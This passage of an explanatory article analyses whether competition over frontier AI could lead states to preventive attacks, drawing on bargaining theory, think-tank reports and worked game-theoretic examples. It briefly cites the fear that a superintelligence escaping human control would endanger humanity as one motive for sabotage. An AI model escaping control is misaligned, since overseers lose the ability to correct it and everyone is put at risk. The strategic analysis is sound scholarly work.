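# Escalation and preventive military action in contests over frontier AI capability

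## What is a preventive attack, and why might an AI programme provoke one?

A preventive attack is one that a state carries out now, by force, sabotage or cyberattack, because it expects a rival to be stronger later. States have attacked, or considered attacking, rivals' nuclear programmes for this reason. Strategists now ask whether the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give governments a similar motive, especially in the competition between the United States and China.

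A government might receive intelligence that a rival country's AI programme is a year or two away from a system that would give it a large and lasting military and economic lead. The government could wait, using the time to speed up its own programme or steal the rival's results, or it could bargain, offering something in return for limits on the system or a share of its benefits. It could also sabotage the programme, perhaps by corrupting software or cutting the power supply, or fire missiles at the data centres, the warehouses of specialised chips on which developers train and run AI systems. Waiting keeps the peace for now, but a strike may become less useful each month, because a rival that has gained its advantage may be able to defend itself or retaliate in ways that it cannot today.

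Analysts in Washington already discuss such choices in public. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", in a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He treated missiles and bombs as the final option, with the highest risk of escalation. TechRadar's headline presents a proposal to prepare as a call to bomb, while The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026)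 is closer to the report. In China's state-run press, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* likened the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned that such ideas could pass from think tanks into official policy.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

Strategists would call the American idea a preventive attack, though Global Times described it as a "preemptive strike". A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes that its rival is about to attack. It launches a preventive attack because of what it expects the rival to be able to do in some years' time, even if the rival is peaceful now. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre to keep China from reaching AGI, the attack would be preventive. Fear of a preventive attack can set off a preemptive one, as it would if China saw American bombers preparing for that mission and hit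 their airfields first.

Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence for the research organisation RAND, says in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a preemptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not. A government that bombed an AI laboratory would find it hard to plead self-defence, because an unfinished AI system is not an attack in preparation. It might argue that no defence would be possible by the time the danger became imminent, but that is the reasoning behind preventive war. Mueller is discussing wars, so his remark leaves open how the law would treat a covert intrusion into a rival's computers.

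His definition of a preventive attack is broad enough to include such an intrusion. It covers any action by which a state tries to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict, or to remove a threat altogether, using armed force or related means such as cyberattack. It excludes only the tools of normal peaceful competition. The targets might be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the AI models themselves, or people, from researchers to investors. The means include missile strikes, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats and psychological warfare. Standard definitions of preventive war are narrower, and cover only cases where a state goes to war because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later.

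The wide definition suits AI, since some of the means on the list are cheap and hard to trace. Its drawback is that two analysts who disagree about the likelihood of a "preventive attack" may have different events in mind, such as a corrupted data file and an air campaign.

An attack is preventive because of its motive, which cannot be inferred from the target alone. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it or to apply pressure. Iran's missile strikes on Amazon's data centres, which TechRadar cites as a sign that such attacks work, came during a wider conflict with the United States. A state that is falling behind might attack preventively, but so might a state that already had AGI, to keep others from catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette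 and Demelash ask about the temptation to attack both to secure the advantages of AGI for oneself and to deny them to a rival.

### The advantage that a rival might fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems that exist at a given time. AGI and superintelligence are particular levels of capability, which authors define differently. For AGI, CNAS requires only human-level performance across many tasks. Mueller also requires that the system can improve itself and create new applications on its own. This condition matters more for strategy because enthusiasts base their predictions of explosive growth and new weapons on it. Writing in 2025, Mueller did not expect such a system before the 2030s, and he expected armies and economies to take more than a few years after that to absorb it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as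 AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* requires that it exceed human capabilities in all strategically important domains, so it could still be poor at other tasks, such as writing novels.

The most important kind of lead in this debate is a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as a permanent lead that lets a state get its way with every instrument of power. A state that could dominate its rivals for only two years before they caught up would not have a decisive advantage in this sense, and its rivals would have less reason to gamble on war. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction between "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, and a "strategic monopoly", which would also upend the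 nuclear balance and let its holder decide its rivals' fate. Against a nuclear-armed country, only a strategic monopoly comes close to a decisive advantage.

By Mueller's count, advocates attribute four powers to AGI:

- offensive military and cyber power against which other states could not protect themselves;
- strategic defences that would make their owner invulnerable, even to a large nuclear strike;
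- economic growth so explosive that it would shift the international distribution of power;
- tools of information control that could manipulate a rival's political system.

For example, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a cyberweapon might suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or that new sensors might make the ocean "transparent" and expose the submarines on which nuclear retaliation depends. They also suggest that AI agents able to do the work of skilled employees would turn capital into labour, so a country's stock of AI chips could come to matter as its population once did.

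Much of this rests on the idea that AI would speed up research in every other military technology. An OpenAI paper on international security gives a hypothetical case in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that rate would bring a century's worth of progress at the old one, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, chosen to show how quickly a weapon with a long service life could become obsolete.

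Advocates also draw on history. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers but destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Better sensors and guided munitions plainly outweighed numbers. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the case supports the claim about irresistible offence only for wars between conventional forces.

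All four powers are disputed. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost, which would sometimes be unworkable. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI. A commentary from LawAI treats nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, as the most important element of the race.

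A government can attack on a false belief, however, so Mueller gives more weight to what leaders expect of AGI than to what it will really do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes the corresponding fear on the losing side, which is economic, technological and military subjugation. Mazarr also mentions the fear that a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger humanity as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues count such a loss of control among the reasons states might threaten sabotage. A rival's promise of peaceful use would not remove this fear, because even a well-intentioned rival could lose control.

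A government that fears a rival's AI programme will attack only if deterrence also fails, which Mueller notes requires it to conclude that using force is a good idea despite the risks. Patell and Guest separate three doubts that a rival of the United States might hold: whether AI can yield a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave the first a probability of one half, and gave each of the others even odds if the one before it held, it would put the overall danger at one in eight. That is still a large risk when the outcome is the end of the state. Scholars differ widely on how likely an attack is.

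### Firms and governments

Private companies build much of frontier AI. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two races, one among around five companies (perhaps two, at most a dozen) and the other between the United States and China. The American side is mainly private firms, and the government buys from them. Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled. China's aims may also differ. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

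Private ownership may give a laboratory little protection from a foreign government. The United States can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, and Patell and Guest point to awards for military AI to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. The government could also form closer ties with the companies in future. Even if it did neither, a rival might believe in ties that do not exist. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently connected the firm's capabilities with American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

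The opposite mistake is also possible. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and wield an AGI built by an American company. They might also be content to let American firms build it first and then put the technology to better use themselves. In that case, espionage would serve them better than bombing the laboratories, which would destroy the research they hoped to copy.

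### Games, equilibria and beliefs

Scholars often study such choices with game-theoretic models. A model lists the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and a payoff, which is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A strategy is a complete plan of action, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only its own. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the best-known game of this type to AI. In a simple version with invented payoffs, two states each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the rival does, racing brings one point more, so the equilibrium is for both to race, even though both would do better if both held back. This result depends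 entirely on the payoffs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include the accumulating risks of misuse, of systems that depart from their makers' intentions and of the technology's spread, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In many of these games, players do not know each other's type, a hidden characteristic such as whether a state would use a decisive advantage aggressively or with restraint. Each player begins with a probability for each type and revises it by Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the type more likely to have produced the evidence. Suppose China thinks the United States is equally likely to be aggressive or restrained, and a Washington think tank then publishes a report on striking Chinese data centres. If the chance of such a report is 90 per cent under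 an aggressive government and 60 per cent under a restrained one, the probability that the government is aggressive rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 60 per cent. The movement of American bombers into range would be much stronger evidence. If its chance is 30 per cent under an aggressive government and 2 per cent under a restrained one, the probability rises from 50 per cent to about 94 per cent. Evidence that both types are equally likely to produce changes nothing, and a verbal promise of restraint is often such evidence, because an aggressive state can make it just as easily.

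## Why would states fight over AI when a bargain would cost less?

War destroys lives, money and often part of whatever the two sides are fighting over. Governments that foresee this could agree in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce, and both would avoid these losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats why they sometimes fight anyway as the central puzzle about war. He argues that an explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding such a settlement, or from trusting each other to honour it. Showing that a government expected to gain more by fighting than it would lose is not enough, in his view, because a settlement could have given it as much with smaller losses.

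### The bargaining range

In Fearon's illustration, two players divide 100 dollars. Either can go to war instead, which costs each player 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30 dollars.

More generally, suppose State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses worth a fraction a of the stake to A and a fraction b to State B. A prefers peace if its share is above p − a, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + b. The shares between those two figures form the bargaining range, whose width, a + b, equals the combined losses from war. Greater strength gets A better terms, but the range remains. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose a tenth of the stake by fighting, any deal that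 gives A between 70 and 90 per cent is better for both.

The result holds only if neither government enjoys gambling for its own sake and the stake can be divided. Some stakes, such as a throne, seem indivisible, and Fearon accepts that this could in principle cause a war. He doubts that it often does, because governments can add money or concessions on other issues to the deal. Robert Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argues that war over an indivisible prize is itself a destructive lottery, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds without fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisibility as a problem of enforcement. A decisive strategic advantage looks like an indivisible prize, since only one state can hold it. The United States and China could in theory draw lots for the right to build superintelligence,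 but the loser would have a strong incentive to ignore the result.

### When states hide what they would accept

Bargaining can fail because of private information, meaning that a state knows something about its own capability or intentions that its rival does not. Suppose A offers B a share of a stake worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 20, and it would cost B 10 if B is resolute or 40 if B is reluctant. Only B knows which it is. War is therefore worth 40 to a resolute B and 10 to a reluctant one.

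If A offers 40, B accepts whether it is reluctant or resolute, and A keeps 60. If A offers only 10, a reluctant B accepts and A keeps 90, but a resolute B fights, and the war is worth 30 to A. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is reluctant, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 on average. That is better than a certain 60, so A makes the low offer and runs a 30 per cent risk of a war that neither side wants.

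B cannot prevent this by announcing that it is resolute, because a reluctant B would make the same announcement to get the better offer. Fearon proves for a model of this kind that A makes the same demand whatever B says, provided A does not choose its demands at random. To be believed, B has to do something a reluctant state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and such actions can themselves lead to war. In July 1914 German leaders gave little weight to Russia's warnings that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

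Governments also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. A state with a new AI-designed cyberweapon would face the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon might show the target which flaw to fix.

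This account cannot predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Powell objects instead that the standard models of private information fit the events of 1939 badly. In those models, a state that knew everything about its opponent would always prefer concessions, however large, to fighting, because it would avoid the losses of war. But after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more certain of his aims and less willing to satisfy them. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". In Powell's reading, Hitler's doubts about British resolve affected the timing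 of the war, but he would eventually have fought Britain without them.

### How a shift in power can cause a war

Powell studies what happens when both sides know everything that matters. War can still follow from a commitment problem, in which a bargain between a state rising in relative power and a declining one fails because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once it is stronger.

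Suppose a declining state and its rival share a stake worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the stake is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 over this year and all later ones. The winner of a war takes everything for good, and each side loses 1 by fighting. The declining state would have a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 10 per cent chance from next year onwards.

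If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. An equal split every year would be worth 5 to each state, so both would prefer that to war. But next year the rising state could expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a war, and it would no longer settle for 5. It would then leave its rival at most 10 − 8 = 2. Even if the rising state gives up the whole stake in the first year, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state. The declining state therefore attacks, although an enforceable equal split would have left both states better off.

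The figure of 2.8 applies if the rising state concedes as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's version, the rising state dictates terms each year and leaves its rival only enough to prevent a war, which is nothing after the shift. Peace is then worth only the 1 that the declining state gets in the first year, so it attacks if war would cost it less than 4. If the rising state instead concedes as much as it credibly can, and war costs both sides the same, war is certain only when it costs each side less than about 1.6. When the cost is between about 1.6 and 4, peace depends on who sets the terms after the shift.

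Powell states the general condition as

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting, B is the value of the whole stake, t is the present year and δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The left side measures the shift in power and the right side measures what war would waste. In the example the shift is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 and the waste is 10 − (4 + 4) = 2, so bargaining fails. (Powell usually lets war destroy a fraction of the stake, whereas the example follows Fearon in giving each side a fixed cost.)

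Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on the size and speed of the shift and on the cost of war. The values are for the declining state.

| Case | Fighting now | Most that peace can credibly give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% in one year | 4 | 2.8 | War |
| Chance of winning stays at 50% | 4 | 6.4 | Peace |
| Chance of winning falls by 5 points a year for eight years | 4 | 5.95 | Peace |
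| Chance falls to 10% in one year, but war costs each side 10 | −5 | At least 1 | Peace |

If power shifts slowly, the declining state ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but it has no reason to attack. The rising state can keep the peace by conceding 85 per cent of the stake in the first year, 80 per cent in the second and so on down to 50 per cent in the eighth. A sudden shift leaves no time for these yearly concessions.

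The last row represents nuclear war, which is so costly that the declining state would rather lose the entire stake. But Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of the stake. If a government expected defeat in an AI race to end its independence, it would value the stake much more, and the relative cost of the same destruction would be smaller. A limited strike might also carry only a risk of nuclear war. If that risk were 10 per cent and a nuclear war would cost 20, the expected cost would be 2, below Fearon's threshold of 4.

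Fearon says that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pressed Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans without ever attacking it, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

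Preemptive war can arise from the same mechanism. If each side would have a 70 per cent chance of winning by striking first but only 30 per cent if struck first, and war would cost them a combined total of less than 40 per cent of the stake, then under any division at least one side would expect to do better by attacking. A state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as a sudden shift in power.

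Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a war that removed the rival would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller fraction of resources than the two together spend on deterrence. An AI race that consumed a large part of both economies for decades could tempt states to war in the same way.

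### From the model to AI

Delaney's September 2025 post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two main explanations for war to artificial superintelligence. On private information, he notes that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it. He gives more weight to the commitment problem. A country's promises normally have some value because breaking a treaty risks the loss of trade and military cooperation. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those penalties, even for breaking promises it made before it gained the advantage.

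Delaney thinks it more likely than not that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would gain a decisive advantage. Other countries might accept this if they could be sure of keeping their independence and sharing in the new wealth. Without that assurance, they would in his view have a strong self-interested case for what he calls pre-emptive war, though the motive he describes is preventive.

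One reader of the post put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because few of the expected weapons would reliably stop a nuclear power from retaliating. In the model, this disagreement can determine whether the declining state attacks. Suppose that a rival is certain to reach superintelligence next year, and that this cuts the declining state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 10 per cent with probability q and otherwise leaves it unchanged. War still costs each side 1. If the rival will dictate terms afterwards, the declining state attacks when q is above about 17 per cent. If the rival will concede all that it credibly can, the declining state attacks only when q is above about 67 per cent. At the reader's estimate, it does not attack in either case. At an estimate just above one half, the lowest that Delaney's view allows, it attacks only if the rival will dictate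 terms.

Partial reassurance might also be worthwhile, given the gap between 17 and 67 per cent. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep adversaries below the threshold for preventive war merely by making them more confident that it would not trample them. A rising state could also limit its own strength, which Fearon compares to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others gain too. If the rival in the first example held back enough to leave the declining state a one-in-four chance of winning, a peaceful bargain would become possible. An AI power might do this by sharing its models or chips. Such transfers are hard to take back, so they are more credible than a promise, but they would also help the recipient build weapons.

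Readers also disagreed about speed. A second reader expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product for a long time, with military uses spreading as gradually as those of computers did, which would resemble the slow case in the table. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives reasons to expect faster change. He uses the bargaining model to study conflict between AI systems and humanity, but some of his points also apply to states: steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability, and AI systems might improve themselves. If armies absorb a new system as slowly as Mueller expects, a rival may have time to bargain even after a sudden breakthrough, except perhaps where the system can act through software alone.

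### Where the assumptions are weakest

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, much as Root's model of the AGI race does. Powell shows how a war can start when this assumption fails. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the stake. Two unified states would both accept any deal that gave the first between 40 and 60 per cent. But suppose a faction rules the first state, and takes nine tenths of the state's share while in power and one tenth if it loses power. If the faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power after a settlement but a 90 per cent chance after a victory, it will refuse any deal that gives the state less than about 66 per cent. The other side would rather fight than concede more than 60 per cent.

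Advanced AI could make domestic politics matter more in decisions about war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, argues that a system which gave a state an international advantage would also give the people controlling the system unprecedented power at home. Officials, military leaders and company executives in the rising state would then disagree about whether the programme was worth a war, or even worth completing. The declining state's government might attack if it expected a rival's success to discredit it, even when the country as a whole would do better to bargain.

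The argument also assumes that both sides can see the shift coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts this, because policymakers have no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it might not last. The paper also suggests that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, especially if the rival's leading systems were clearly in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. If policymakers became alarmed only then, there could be very little time to negotiate. And if the rival can conceal its programme, the declining state may have to act on suspicion alone.

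The last assumption is that a war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting can solve a commitment problem without destroying one of the states. Unless the war removes the source of the rival's growth, the shift in power resumes afterwards. This objection is serious for AI because a rival that loses a data centre may keep its researchers and designs.

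Suppose instead that a strike is certain to succeed but delays the shift by only two years, during which the states split the stake equally. Those two years are worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 to the declining state. The rising state then concedes everything for one last year, which is worth 0.81 today, before taking everything itself. The strike therefore brings the declining state 1.76, less its cost. Without a strike, the last year of concessions comes now and is worth 1. The declining state gains from striking only if the strike costs it less than 0.76, compared with 4 when a war settled the matter permanently. A major war would almost certainly cost more than 0.76, but a cyberattack that the rival could not trace might cost less.

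## When would a state strike a programme it cannot see clearly?

The declining state in Powell's model knows when power will shift. A government watching a foreign AI programme would know much less. It might have satellite pictures, intercepted messages and perhaps an informant, and would have to judge from these whether the rival was close to a dangerous capability or years away.

### The belief that justifies a strike

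Suppose a state loses L if its rival succeeds. A strike costs it c, which includes the expected harm from retaliation, and stops the rival with probability s. If the state believes with probability b that the rival is close to success, waiting costs it bL on average. Striking costs c + (1 − s)bL, because the strike may fail. The strike is the cheaper choice when

b > c/(sL).

With L = 10, c = 2 and s = 1, the threshold for striking is 20 per cent. A state that initially puts the probability that a programme is real at 30 per cent would strike without further information, and seven in ten such strikes would hit a harmless programme. Suppose the state also has an intelligence service that catches 80 per cent of real programmes and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of harmless ones. In 1,000 such situations, the 300 real programmes produce 240 alarms and the 700 harmless ones produce 140.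 After an alarm, the state's estimate rises to 240/380, or about 63 per cent, and the state strikes. If there is no alarm, the estimate falls to 60/620, or about 10 per cent, and the state waits.

With intelligence, the state carries out 380 strikes instead of 1,000. But about 37 per cent of the 380 hit a harmless programme, and the state misses 60 real programmes. The next table varies one number at a time.

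| Change to the example | Threshold | Belief after an alarm | Belief without an alarm | When the state strikes | Strikes that hit a harmless programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 63% | 10% | After an alarm | 37% |
| Strike works half the time | 40% | 63% | 10% | After an alarm | 37% |
| Strike works a quarter of the time | 80% | 63% | 10% | Never | None |
| Strike costs 0.5 | 5% | 63% | 10% | Always | 70% |
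| False alarms on 5% of harmless programmes | 20% | 87% | 8% | After an alarm | 13% |
| False alarms on 50% of harmless programmes | 20% | 41% | 15% | After an alarm | 59% |

The row where the attacker loses little by striking matters most for AI. Such a state will attack even after a reassuring report, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 is worse than a certain loss of 0.5. The attack does not have to be reliable. Sabotage that loses the attacker 0.05 and works one time in ten has the same 5 per cent threshold.

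### When the rival decides whether to arm

In this example three programmes in ten are real, whatever the state does. But a rival that knew it was being watched would consider the risk of a strike before starting a programme. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) builds the rival's decision into the theory of preventive war. Earlier theory traced large and rapid shifts in power to causes that no one chooses, such as economic growth, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from military investments, which governments decide to make.

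In their model, the rival decides whether to arm. The other state, here called the watcher, sees that decision imperfectly and chooses whether to attack before the new weapons are ready. In a simplified game with invented numbers, the rival loses 1 by arming and gains 5 if it completes the programme. If the watcher strikes, the rival loses 5 whether or not it is arming. The watcher still loses 10 if the rival succeeds, and it loses 2 if it strikes. A strike always works.

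If the shift in power is small, the watcher would lose only 1 by allowing it and more than 1 by striking. The rival can therefore arm openly without provoking a war.

There is also no war if the shift is large and the watcher can see it coming. The watcher would certainly strike a rival that it saw arming, so the rival would lose 6 by arming and gain nothing. The rival therefore stays unarmed, and the watcher never has to strike. This result qualifies the argument about commitment problems, because a large, rapid shift does not lead to war if it depends on a choice that the other side can see and punish in time.

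War becomes possible when the shift is large and hidden. Suppose the watcher detects only 30 per cent of arming rivals but never raises a false alarm. If it struck only with proof, arming would be worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 1 to the rival, so the rival would arm. But if the rival were sure to arm, the watcher would strike without proof. And if the watcher always struck, the rival would not spend anything on arming, so the watcher would have no reason to strike.

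In the only equilibrium, neither side can predict the other. The rival arms with a probability of about 26 per cent, and the watcher strikes with a probability of 50 per cent when it has detected nothing. The rival then expects to lose 2.5 whether it arms or not, and a watcher that has detected nothing puts the chance that the rival is arming at exactly 20 per cent, its threshold for striking. Leaders need not choose at random, because the probabilities can stand for things that the other side cannot observe, such as the balance of opinion in a cabinet. Overall, the watcher strikes 54 per cent of the time, and about 68 per cent of its strikes hit a rival that was not arming.

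A watcher that reasons correctly will still sometimes attack an unarmed rival, because the rival would arm if the watcher always waited for proof. In this game, peace returns once the watcher can detect 40 per cent of arming rivals, because the rival then no longer gains by arming secretly. If the watcher lost 1 instead of 2 by striking, the rival would arm only 14 per cent of the time, but about 83 per cent of strikes would hit an unarmed rival.

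### Waiting until the rival is close

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the state considering a strike is unsure whether its rival has a programme at all. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, point out that in some important cases the state already knew the programme existed. The United States, for example, knew about the Soviet atomic programme long before it succeeded, but did not know how far it had got. Washington and Beijing are in a similar position over frontier AI, since each knows that the other country is building it.

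In Bas and Coe's model, one state already has a new military technology and its rival may acquire it in any year. This example uses the same stake of 1 a year and discount factor of 0.9 as the example of Powell's model. The leading state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 50 per cent chance once both states have the technology. War permanently reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. Fighting now is therefore worth (0.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 8 to the leading state.

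If it waits, it can demand the whole stake for a year. After that, if the rival has succeeded, the leading state's future is worth 6, because it has to give the rival 0.4 a year to keep the peace. If the rival has not succeeded, the leader can still fight for 8. With a probability λ that the rival succeeds this year, waiting is worth

1 + 0.9 × [6λ + 8(1 − λ)] = 8.2 − 1.8λ.

The leading state attacks only if λ is above about 11 per cent. If each side lost 0.2 a year from war instead, the leading state would not attack even if the rival were certain to succeed.

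A programme's chance of succeeding in a given year usually grows as it advances, so the leading state may wait years before attacking. Suppose the chance is 2 per cent in the first year and rises by two points a year, and the leading state attacks when it reaches 12 per cent, at the start of the sixth year. By then the rival has had a 27 per cent chance of succeeding first, which Bas and Coe call getting "lucky". A state that allows a rival to catch up may therefore have been willing to fight but waited too long.

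War can also start when neither state has the technology, as is now the case with AGI. In this part of the model, the decision to attack depends on the expected shift in power, averaged over the possible winners of the race. If two evenly matched states have the same chance of getting there first, the expected shift is zero and neither attacks. If one is much more likely to win, the other may attack early, particularly if it expects a war later anyway. Bas and Coe argue that uncertainty about what the next technology will do makes such an early war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, an article on sudden changes in the balance of power, argues more broadly that states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and that models that ignore this uncertainty predict too much war. Drawing partly on this literature, Burdette and Demelash judge a preventive war over AGI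 unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

### How silence changes a watcher's estimate

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a watcher that learns about a rival's programme while it waits. The programme has an early and a late stage, and it can succeed only from the late one. In some years the watcher finds out which stage the programme has reached, and in others it learns nothing. In the case Bas and Coe analyse most closely, the watcher attacks at once if it finds the programme in the late stage. If it finds the programme in the early stage, it becomes less suspicious. When it learns nothing, it becomes more suspicious, because the rival has had another year to advance.

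If an early programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of reaching the late stage, and a late one has a 20 per cent chance each year of succeeding, a report that the programme is early soon becomes outdated. The watcher's belief that the programme is late rises to 17 per cent after one year without news, 29 per cent after two, 38 per cent after three and 44 per cent after four. If the watcher attacks once its belief passes 40 per cent, it attacks after the fourth year, when there is still a 56 per cent chance that the programme is early. If no one had been watching during those four years, the rival would have had a 26 per cent chance of finishing before the attack. Depending on luck, the same policy can lead to a mistaken war or a surprise success for the rival.

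In Bas and Coe's account, better monitoring can also backfire. Each report that the programme is still early resets to zero the watcher's belief that it is advanced, and gives the rival another four years before the watcher would attack merely because it had heard nothing new. A watcher with better sources catches more late programmes, but it also receives more reports of early ones. Bas and Coe conclude that measures meant to prevent proliferation, including better monitoring and efforts to delay a programme, may sometimes encourage it.

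Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises their evidence, which comes from a dataset of 219 cases. In peacetime, preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases where estimates put the programme less than four years from success, and in 1.9 per cent of cases where success was further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when they thought the programme was close to success. This pattern fits the model, but attacks were rare in both groups, so the threefold difference rests on very few events. Even governments that believed a programme was close to success usually did not attack.

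A government that fears an attack on its programme might instead offer to stop it in return for concessions. In later work, Bas and Coe find that such deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The late deal has to offer the state more, although it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects the late deal will refuse the early one and keep working. If AI followed the same pattern, a government that offered more as its rival advanced would give the rival a reason to advance.

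### Opening up or staying ambiguous

A rival that is not building a weapon could try to prove it. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a rival with three options. It can build a bomb in secret, refrain from building but keep its facilities closed, or refrain and open them, which removes the danger of an attack. Some governments would lose little by opening up. Others would rather suffer an attack than lose face at home or show their other enemies that they have no bomb. The state watching the rival does not know which kind of government it faces. It has intelligence on whether the rival has a bomb, which is correct with a known probability called its precision.

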